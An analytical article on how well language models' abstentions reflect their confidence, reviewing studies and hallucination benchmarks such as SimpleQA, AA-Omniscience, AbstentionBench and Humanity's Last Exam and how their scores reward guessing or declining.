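Decisions at several thresholds reveal a model's confidence only if the model really compares the two, and checking this requires a measure of confidence taken separately from the decision. Kumaran and colleagues collected such measures. Their paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, makes the strongest case that abstention carries information about a model's confidence. They gave each of 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA four answer options, exactly one of them correct, and ran four phases:

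1. The models answered with no way to abstain, and the researchers recorded their confidence.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth choice that let them abstain.
3. The researchers changed the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to see whether its abstention rate would change.
4. The researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ran from 0% to 100%.

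Confidence must be measured before the fifth option, abstaining, appears. After GPT-4o received a threshold instruction, the probabilities it gave the four real options mostly reflected its decision whether to abstain (their correlation with abstention was −0.91), so they could not be used to explain that decision.

The main measure was the probability of the chosen option's token after temperature scaling. This method divides a model's logits $z$ by a constant $\tau$ before converting them into probabilities:

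$$\text{scaled probabilities} = \text{softmax}(z/\tau)$$

A constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Kumaran and colleagues fitted the constant on 1,000 other questions and got 4.1 for GPT-4o, which lowers 99% confidence in one of two answers to about 75%.

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and so reached a selective accuracy of 69.1%. It abstained more often on questions where its confidence had been low in the first phase. Kumaran and colleagues described this with a gradual threshold,

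$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(T - C)/s}},$$

where $C$ is the confidence, $T$ the implicit threshold and $s$ the softness of the transition. For GPT-4o they found a threshold of about 77% and a softness of 20 percentage points. The 77% is less firm than it looks, since it comes from a fit that includes other predictors. Their published coefficients for confidence alone, 2.746 and −4.871, put the threshold at 2.746/4.871, or 56%.

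GPT-4o's confidence predicted its abstentions much better than the other predictors did. Pseudo-R² measures how much a predictor improves on giving every question the same chance of abstention. It was 0.106 for confidence, 0.019 for the question's difficulty, 0.017 for features of its wording and topic, and 0.005 for how closely Wikipedia text matched it. The other three models also abstained more when their confidence was low.

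### Two meanings for one option

The second-phase prompt told the models that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options", although every question had one. It also told them to choose option 5 if they saw no clearly correct answer, because it was better to be safe than sorry. Choosing option 5 could therefore mean either "none of the above" or "I'm not sure".

The link between abstention and low confidence is consistent with the model either not knowing the answer or judging that none of the options is correct. A model that finds no option convincing has low confidence in its best one and some reason to suspect that the right answer is missing. In the second phase, abstentions tended to fall on low-confidence questions, but a fixed prior over the options could produce the same pattern.

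Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. Their result therefore describes only models that abstain fairly often.

### How well the abstentions identify errors

The published percentages also allow a calculation that is not in the paper. Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-4o got 637 right and 363 wrong when it had to answer. With option 5 available, it gave 300 right answers and 134 wrong ones. If its preferred answers stayed the same, it withheld 229 of the 363 wrong answers (63%) and 337 of the 637 right ones (53%). Its sensitivity was

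$$d' = z(0.631) - z(0.529) = 0.33 - 0.07 = 0.26,$$

where random abstention would score 0.

GPT-4o's token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. If the confidence of each group follows a normal curve and the two curves have equal spread, AUROC converts into sensitivity by

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUROC}).$$

The AUROC on these questions was 0.746, which gives a sensitivity of 0.94. Under the same assumption, if GPT-4o had abstained on the 56.6% of questions where it was least confident, it would have been right on about 82% of the rest instead of 69%.

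| Model | Abstentions | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | $d'$ of abstentions | $d'$ of token confidence | Selective accuracy | Selective accuracy if token confidence decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 63% | 53% | 0.26 | 0.94 | 69% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 31% | 25% | 0.18 | 0.47 | 57% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.0% | 87% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.67 | 77% | 86% |
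| Qwen3-Next 80B | 43.8% | 53% | 39% | 0.35 | 0.75 | 71% | 78% |

(Kumaran and colleagues give selective accuracies of 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen, which don't match the shares of right and wrong answers they report.)

The paper's main text gives GPT-4o's AUROC as 0.90, which would imply a sensitivity of 1.8 and a selective accuracy of about 94%. But 0.746 is the right comparison, because it comes from the questions on which GPT-4o later abstained, while 0.90 comes from the questions used for temperature scaling. The gap is too large to be due to chance. It could arise if the 0.90 was calculated over all four options of each question instead of only the chosen one, since most wrong options are easy to recognise.

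The assumption that answers stayed the same is only roughly true, since GPT-4o's preferred option changed on 18% of the questions between the first two phases. But for its abstentions to reach a sensitivity of 0.94, a net 56 of its 434 answers would need to have changed from right to wrong when option 5 appeared. That is possible in principle, but almost all the changes would have to be from right to wrong.

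A model's confidence can therefore drive its abstention even though abstention measures that confidence poorly. With a threshold softness of 20 points, GPT-4o abstains on 27% of questions where its confidence is 20 points above the threshold, and answers 27% of those where it is 20 points below. GPT-4o always returned its most probable token in this test, so random sampling can't explain these exceptions, and something other than the measured confidence must have decided many of them. The gap between confidence and abstention may also depend on the model or task, since in Moon's comparison at equal coverage, using an external threshold to select questions worked no better than letting the models decide.

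### What else predicts abstention

The confidence a model states when asked also influences whether it abstains. In Kumaran and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's verbal confidence ratings hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.546), but they predicted its abstentions about as well as token confidence did. With the same control variables, the pseudo-R² was 0.148 for the ratings, 0.153 for token confidence and 0.215 for both together. Gemma's ratings predicted its abstentions better than its token confidence did, although they were worse at identifying its errors.

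Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflect a separate evaluation of the answer, and that models may be able to detect errors using information missing from their token probabilities. The low AUROCs suggest that the models detect few errors this way. The results would be the same if the models were more cautious about certain questions, giving lower ratings and abstaining more often whether or not their answers were right.

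Gemma's activations suggest that something besides confidence also influences abstention. Its activations just before it answered in the first phase predicted its later abstentions with an AUROC of 0.77 (0.5 is chance), even after the researchers accounted for both measures of confidence. The part of the activations that tracked correctness added nothing (0.51), so the extra information was not about whether the answer was right. Question difficulty and topic didn't account for it either. Kumaran and colleagues do not determine what the information is.

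### Steering the decision

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's activations directly. They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, its best answer was far more probable than option 5, and on the other 25 the gap was small. They then subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's. Adding the resulting vector while Gemma answered new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting the vector should make it less confident.

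Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of the new questions. Averaged over 11 layers, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The steering vector was at most 6% of the size of the activations it changed. An internal state that exists before Gemma answers can therefore control whether it abstains.

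It is less clear whether that state is confidence. The researchers selected the questions by the gap between answering and abstaining, so the vector may partly represent a preference for option 5. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability shifting between option 5 and the real answers. But Gemma abstains exactly when option 5 is the most probable choice, so this shift is nearly the same as the outcome it is supposed to explain.

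Steering also did little to improve Gemma's choice of which questions to answer. When it abstained on 66.5% of questions, it was right on 59.2% of the rest, compared with 55.1% when it had to answer all 1,000 questions in the first phase. It withheld right answers at almost the same rate as wrong ones, so steering mostly changed how often it abstained.

### Following a stated threshold

The fourth phase gives better evidence that models use confidence, because the threshold for answering changed and a fixed habit would not change with it. Kumaran and colleagues told each model to rate its confidence silently and answer only if the rating was above the threshold. Choosing option 5 now meant asking a better-informed model for advice. Both the threshold and the confidence recorded in the first phase strongly predicted abstention in all four models, though the fitted rules differed between models.

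| Model | Change in threshold that offsets one more point of confidence | Threshold at which it abstains half the time, when 50% confident | When 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule-follower | 1.00 | 50% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | Below 0% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 34% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.05 | 44% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 1.49 | 22% | 67% |

Under its fitted rule, GPT-4o abstains more than half the time when it is 50% confident, at every threshold, even 0%, where it should always answer. These figures leave out the difficulty term in the fitted equation, and without it DeepSeek-V3 looks close to ideal. If difficulty enters the equation as it did in the second phase, DeepSeek's 76% rises to about 96% for a question of average difficulty, and it answers too often.

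Higher thresholds made GPT-4o's answers only slightly more reliable. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by about 1.1 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the threshold. At a threshold of 90%, a calibrated model that followed the instruction would get more than 90% of its answers right.

The wording of the prompt also affected Gemma's abstention. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained on under 5% of the questions at thresholds below 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma can therefore apply a threshold, but a tester who used only the first prompt would have concluded that it ignores thresholds.

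### Self-knowledge or general difficulty

Even if a model abstained on most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, that would not prove that it can detect gaps in its own knowledge. It might have learned which questions are hard for everyone, such as the date of a minor battle, which any model would do well to decline.

Kumaran and colleagues controlled for difficulty, but their measure of it does not separate these explanations. They scored each question by how often GPT-4o got it right in 20 runs with the options shuffled. That score measures what GPT-4o knows, so controlling for it removes part of the self-knowledge the test is meant to detect. The remaining variation in its confidence includes the effect of how the options were arranged. The score also barely predicted when GPT-4o abstained, which is evidence against a close link between its abstentions and what it can reliably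 answer.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could judge their own answers using P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct. For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. Without worked examples, P(True) stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own attempts at a question helped it judge one of them. Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately than those from larger ones, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

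P(IK), the trained prediction of whether the model can answer, was good at ranking trivia questions but transferred unevenly to other tasks.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
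| Mathematics word problems (GSM8k) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer, so it was not just a fixed estimate of the question's difficulty.

To separate self-knowledge from general difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and compared them on trivia questions that only one of them got right. If the model that answered correctly is also the more confident one, general difficulty can't explain the difference, because both models faced the same questions.

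| | Questions only A gets right | Questions only B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's average P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B's average P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher predictions for the questions it could answer, but only by 6 or 7 points. In a second test, each model was trained to predict both its own success and the other's. Model B predicted its own success better than model A predicted B's, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. Both models predicted A's success equally well, at 0.863. The predictions reflected some self-knowledge, but they depended mostly on something that both models could learn.

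In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found even less of an advantage when they trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from MMLU questions alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This near-tie is weak evidence, because Llama's average score on MMLU is 78.3%, so always predicting success would be about as accurate.

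Xiao and colleagues also found that when the predictor could see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. They attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the graded answers of eight models. It predicted Llama 3.1 8B's successes with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a version trained only on Llama's answers. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.865 and 0.811. Much of what predicts one model's errors therefore also predicts other models' errors.

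These results show that an outsider can predict a model's errors about as well as the model can, but the model may still have information of its own. The predictors also learned from thousands of graded answers, which a model doesn't have when it answers a benchmark question. Still, abstaining on the questions it would get wrong is not enough to establish that a model has self-knowledge.

Kadavath's comparison would work with an "I don't know" option. A tester could find the questions that only one of two models answers correctly, then ask both models those questions again with the option added. If each model abstained more on the questions it had gotten wrong, general difficulty would not explain the difference.

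### Familiar names and default refusals

Interpretability research has found one signal that comes closer to self-knowledge. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) examined Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

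Across all four types of entity, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. The known feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the unknown one to "Michael Joordan". Strengthening the unknown feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing the unknown feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known feature reduced them slightly, and in one example led the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist.

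Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which had not yet been trained to refuse, so refusal training seems to have used a distinction the model already had. Their intervention was about twice the size of the activations themselves, far stronger than Kumaran's, but they compared it with boosting ten random features. The intervention had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

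Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model refuses to answer by default, and features that activate for known entities suppress this refusal. The researchers propose that some hallucinations happen when this suppression goes wrong.

A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about it. For example, it may recognise the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award but not know who received it in 2010, which is one of Kumaran's questions. Ferrando and colleagues left out entities about which the model got only one fact right, so their results concern the clearest cases. A model that abstained according to familiarity would do well on a benchmark of invented people but badly on one of obscure facts about famous people.

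These studies also used open-ended questions, and confidence may form differently when a model sees a list of answers. In Kumaran and colleagues' test, Gemma's activations at the end of the question, before the options, did not predict its confidence but did slightly predict its later abstentions. Familiarity with the subject is one possible reason for the slight link to abstention, though the researchers did not test it.

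### What post-training does to confidence

Base models, which are trained mainly to predict text before any post-training, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between responses, harm calibration even when accuracy improves. Test results from one model may therefore not apply to a later version trained from the same base.

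Temperature scaling can easily correct some of this miscalibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three evaluations. The newer models tested by Kumaran and colleagues needed higher temperatures, from 4.1 for GPT-4o to 29.3 for DeepSeek-V3. With two answer options, a temperature of 29.3 reduces 99% confidence to 54%. Scaling lowered the newer models' expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.24–0.39 to 0.03–0.11.

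Other distortions depend on the conversation. The 2026 paper *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares a model's confidence in an answer presented as its own with its confidence in the same answer presented as a user's.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that models were consistently more confident in answers presented as their own. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user gave the answer and as high as 60% when the model did. This effect may have influenced Kumaran's verbal ratings, since the prompt described each answer as one the model had given before. The paper also reports little difference between the models' confidence in right and wrong answers, a problem that temperature scaling would not fix.

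The standard reward in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) cites evidence that even well-calibrated models tend to become overconfident under such training. In the paper's experiments, adding a reward for calibration made models better calibrated, including on kinds of task not used in training.

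*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards on three small models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B). The models were most overconfident after training that rewarded only correctness. Qwen 2.5 3B was well calibrated on a set of mathematics problems after training with rewards based on the Brier score.

Recent frontier models' stated confidence can still be a poor guide to whether an individual answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a test in which six models had to identify an answer written by a 17-year-old. The correlation between stated confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. This is one unusual task, and models may judge their factual knowledge better.

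Claude Fable 5 also gave lower confidence ratings than DeepSeek V4, averaging 67.7 (standard deviation 7.0) compared with 88.0 (standard deviation 5.2). If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a rule to abstain below 75% would make Claude Fable 5 decline about 85% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 fewer than 1%. For both models, which questions were declined would have hardly any relation to which answers were right.

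## What hallucination benchmarks infer from abstention

Hallucination benchmarks usually ask open questions, so a model abstains in its own words instead of choosing an option. SimpleQA is the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used to test stated thresholds. A grading model marks each response as right, wrong or not attempted, and testers combine the three counts into a score. The choice of score can affect whether a model that often abstains looks better or worse than one that always guesses.

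*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two small OpenAI reasoning models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. (OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* calls GPT-5-mini gpt-5-thinking-mini and lists it as o4-mini's successor.) The paper uses SimpleQA's standard prompt, which doesn't mention scoring, and a version that gives credit only for right answers and tells the models to make their best guess.

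| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Standard | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22.1% |
| o4-mini | Standard | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21.1% |
| | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20.3% |

With the standard prompt, o4-mini has higher accuracy than the newer model but gives 3.7 times as many wrong answers. A 2025 article by Kalai and colleagues gives similar figures from the system card: 22% right and 26% wrong for the newer model, and 24% right and 75% wrong for o4-mini. Selective accuracy is therefore 46% for the newer model and 24% for o4-mini.

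When told to guess, both models answered nearly everything and got 20% to 22% right, so they know roughly the same number of these facts. GPT-5-mini scored lower with the standard prompt because it abstained more readily.

Its abstentions also discriminated between right and wrong answers. If its answers stayed the same between the two runs, the questions it had declined added 5.8 points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so it would have been right on only about 9% of those questions. It withheld 73% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones, which gives a sensitivity ($d'$) of 1.23 and a criterion close to zero. o4-mini hardly ever abstained, so its counts provide almost no information about discrimination.

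These counts do not establish whether either model is calibrated. If GPT-5-mini is calibrated and answers only above a single confidence threshold, that threshold must lie between 9%, its accuracy on the questions it declined, and 43.5%, its accuracy on those it answered. If its threshold was above 50%, it was overconfident. Likewise, o4-mini could be a calibrated model that answers however low its confidence, or a badly overconfident one.

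### What each score rewards

Let $c$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and $n$ their total. The last column below shows when answering one more question instead of abstaining raises a model's expected score, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is right.

| Score | Formula | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | An extra answer helps when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
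| Accuracy | $c/n$ | 16.0% | 20.6% | $p > 0$ |
| Selective accuracy | $c/(c+i)$ | 43.5% | 21.1% | $p$ is above current selective accuracy |
| F-score | $2c/(n+c+i)$ | 23.4% | 20.9% | $p$ is above half the current F-score |
| Net score | $100(c-i)/n$ | −4.8 | −56.2 | $p > 0.5$ |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | $i/(i+a)$ | 24.8% | 96.7% | Never |

The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and selective accuracy. SimpleQA uses it, as does SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 questions from Google researchers. It rewards weak models for guessing. A model with an F-score of 20% can expect to raise its score by giving any answer with more than a 10% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 for its use of the net score. They consider the net score's 50% confidence threshold for answering better than accuracy's threshold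 of zero, but not suitable for every use.

A model can lower its hallucination rate by abstaining on questions it would have answered correctly. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and abstentions combined, so right answers don't count in the denominator. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers and 20 wrong ones and abstains 30 times. Its rate is 20/50, or 40%. Turning one abstention into a wrong answer raises the rate to 21/50, or 42%, but turning one into a right answer also raises it, to 20/49, or 40.8%.

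Abstaining at random also lowers the hallucination rate. A model that answers 100 questions and gets 50 right has a rate of 100%, since it never abstains. If it declines half the questions by coin flip, it gives 25 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and its rate falls to 33%. Its selective accuracy is still 50% and its net score is still zero, so the lower rate is not evidence that the model can tell which of its answers are wrong.

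Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple method of reducing hallucinations on four leading models of the time. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The rest of this table follows from the published accuracies and net scores, apart from rounding.

| Model | Consistency check | Right | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate |
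|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| | Yes | 61% | 9% | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | No | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| | Yes | 42% | 14% | 44% | 24% |
| Grok 4 | No | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| | Yes | 36% | 15% | 49% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |
| | Yes | 34% | 20% | 46% | 30% |

Without the check, Gemini 3 Pro had the best net score and the worst hallucination rate. With the check, the same model's hallucination rate fell by about three-quarters and its selective accuracy rose from 72% to 87%. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore supply useful evidence about which of its answers were wrong, but with the standard prompt it almost never used that evidence to abstain, so its abstentions understated its self-knowledge.

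### AA-Omniscience

The company Artificial Analysis runs a larger test of the same kind, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident and states that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but it gives no confidence threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

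The main result is the net score. The hallucination rate is $i/(p+i+a)$, where $p$ is now the number of partly right answers. At launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it rare in practice, since the model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

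The AA-Omniscience paper describes its benchmark as measuring "knowledge calibration" and attributes Claude 4.1 Opus's first place to stronger calibration. But the test doesn't record models' confidence, so it can't show whether their confidence matches their accuracy. A low hallucination rate doesn't even mean that a model's answers are usually right. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates, 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, more than it got right. Grok 4's rate was 64%, but it gave about as many right answers as wrong ones, 39% each. An answer from Grok 4 was therefore more likely to be right than one from Claude 4.5 Haiku.

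The hallucination rate is also easy to misread. In April 2026, bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) called GPT-5.5's rate of 86% "shockingly high". GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or 37% of all questions. The table below calculates such shares from published scores. The first two rows use the spring 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, and the last two use *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026.

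| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Selective accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 70% | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% | 11% | 54 |

(Selective accuracy here leaves out partly right answers. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the spring ones.)

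Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on the October leaderboard, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. Carbon is the safer source for a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. The table doesn't show which model is better at recognising its errors. If Fable declined as many questions as Carbon, it might be just as accurate on the ones it answered. To find out, researchers would have to make the models answer every question or measure their confidence separately.

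The models with the lowest hallucination rates show the limits of the measure most clearly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the October leaderboard, 4%, but it can't have got more than about half the questions right, or its net score would have been among the top three. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, on a late edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard for the original questions. By the same reasoning, it must have declined or only partly answered more than half the questions.

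A small model may have a low hallucination rate because it can tell which questions it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that knows no Māori can say "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while one that knows some has to judge how confident to be. But a model that had learned to decline nearly every question would have the same low rate.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes these measures in the company's overall ranking of models. Out of 100 points, accuracy on the new version counts for 10 and the hallucination rate for 5, with a rate of zero earning the full 5. A model that declined every question would earn 5 points, the same as one that answered everything and got half right. Based on the rounded figures above, if Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered another 1% of the questions instead of abstaining, it would gain 0.10 points for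 accuracy but lose 0.11 through its hallucination rate.

### Questions with no answer

Another approach is to ask questions that a model should decline however much it knows. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. The questions fall into six groups:

- The answer is unknown to anyone.
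- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary fact.
- The user's intention is unclear.

One question gives a dog's prednisone dose as 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. Kirichenko and colleagues created some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems.

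Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, classified each response as an abstention or not, using a broad definition that included caveats, requests for clarification and answers to only part of a question. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample of responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Neither is a reasoning model, so the sample doesn't test the judge on reasoning models' responses.

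The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones. A model could get perfect recall by declining every question, but Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found it generally high.

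Two models with extra training in reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often invented context missing from the question, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. Letting them reason longer generally raised accuracy but further reduced abstention. In a separate series of Llama-based models, the training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers also reduced abstention.

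These results concern models from 2024 and early 2025, and reasoning training need not reduce abstention. o4-mini and GPT-5-mini both reason before they answer, but on SimpleQA o4-mini abstained on 3% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on 63%. The training reward is a more likely cause of the drop in abstention than reasoning itself, because rewarding only right answers gives a model no incentive to abstain.

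Even a perfect score on AbstentionBench would not establish that a model can recognise gaps in its own knowledge, since recognising an unanswerable question is a different skill. If a question about a dog's dose leaves out information needed to calculate it, even a veterinarian couldn't answer.

Questions with outdated answers come closest to testing a model's own limits, because the model must consider when its training ended. On FreshQA, which tests this, more accurate models tended to abstain less. A low abstention score can also be misleading. If a question omits a dog's weight, a model might assume a typical one because it treats the question as an exercise, even if it would readily admit to not knowing an obscure fact.

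### Asking for a confidence number

Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, is a set of 2,500 very hard questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. It asks the model for a percentage confidence with each answer, so testers can compute a calibration error directly. When Kalai and colleagues examined its leaderboard in June 2025, every model was below 30% accuracy and most had a calibration error above 70%. Wang and colleagues still found large errors on HLE in newer models, such as 0.50 for Gemini-3-Flash. (HLE's own measure squares the gaps before averaging them, so it is somewhat stricter.)

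A model that states 90% confidence in every answer can lower its calibration error on HLE just by getting more answers right, so a falling error need not mean that models have become better at judging their own answers.

Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination. A model that invented every answer and stated 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error, while one that was always right but stated 0% confidence each time would have an error of 100%. They add that it may be better to withhold an answer than to give it with a warning that the user ignores.

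A hallucination rate can't replace a calibration error, because the two measure different things. If a model invents every answer but reports 0% confidence in each, its user can see that none of them should be trusted, and a confidence threshold applied afterwards would remove all the errors. HLE records an answer and a confidence for each question, so this can be checked. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions, in its overall ranking, but scores only whether the answers are right.

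### Scoring the probability of "I don't know"

On a multiple-choice test, a tester can also score the probability a model gives to an abstention option, even when the model doesn't choose it. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes to do this with the Distributional Correctness Score:

$$\text{DCS} = (l_c\,p_c - l_w\,P_W)(1 - p_{\text{IDK}}).$$

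Here $p_c$ is the probability of the right answer, $P_W$ the total probability of the wrong ones and $p_{\text{IDK}}$ the probability of "I don't know". The weights $l_c$ and $l_w$ set the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. When both weights are 1, the score ranges from −1, if the model is certain of a wrong answer, to +1, if it is certain of the right one. A model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" scores 0.

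The first two rows below are Burns's example. Both models give the right answer a probability of 40%, more than any other option, so they get the same accuracy score.

| Model | Right answer | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | DCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its doubt over wrong answers | 40% | 59% | 1% | −0.19 |
| Puts most of its doubt on "I don't know" | 40% | 21% | 39% | +0.12 |
| First model with an added habit of saying "I don't know" | 25% | 36% | 39% | −0.07 |

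For the second model, the calculation is $(0.40 - 0.21) \times (1 - 0.39) = 0.12$. Burns describes this model as expressing epistemic humility and considers the first model more dangerous when safety matters. The calculation uses information that is lost when only the chosen letter is recorded, and it distinguishes models that any score based on chosen answers would rank equally.

The interpretation assumes that the probability of "I don't know" expresses a belief about what the model knows. Burns calls the output probabilities the model's "belief state" and treats $p_{\text{IDK}}$ as the chance that the model doesn't believe it knows the answer. But that probability also includes any option prior. The third row keeps the first model's probabilities for the four answers in the same proportions and adds a fixed preference for "I don't know". The score rises from −0.19 to −0.07, although the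 model has gained no information about the question or itself.

The second model's advantage may come from greater knowledge rather than humility. Without the "I don't know" option, it would assign 66% of the remaining probability to the right answer, compared with 40% for the first model.

The score also doesn't reward accurate probabilities. Suppose a model is correctly 60% sure of one answer and 40% sure of another. If it reports those numbers, its expected score is $0.6 \times 0.2 - 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. If it claims certainty in the first answer, its expected score is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.20$. Burns says the aim is trustworthy behaviour, not calibrated probabilities, but in this example the score rewards exaggerated confidence.

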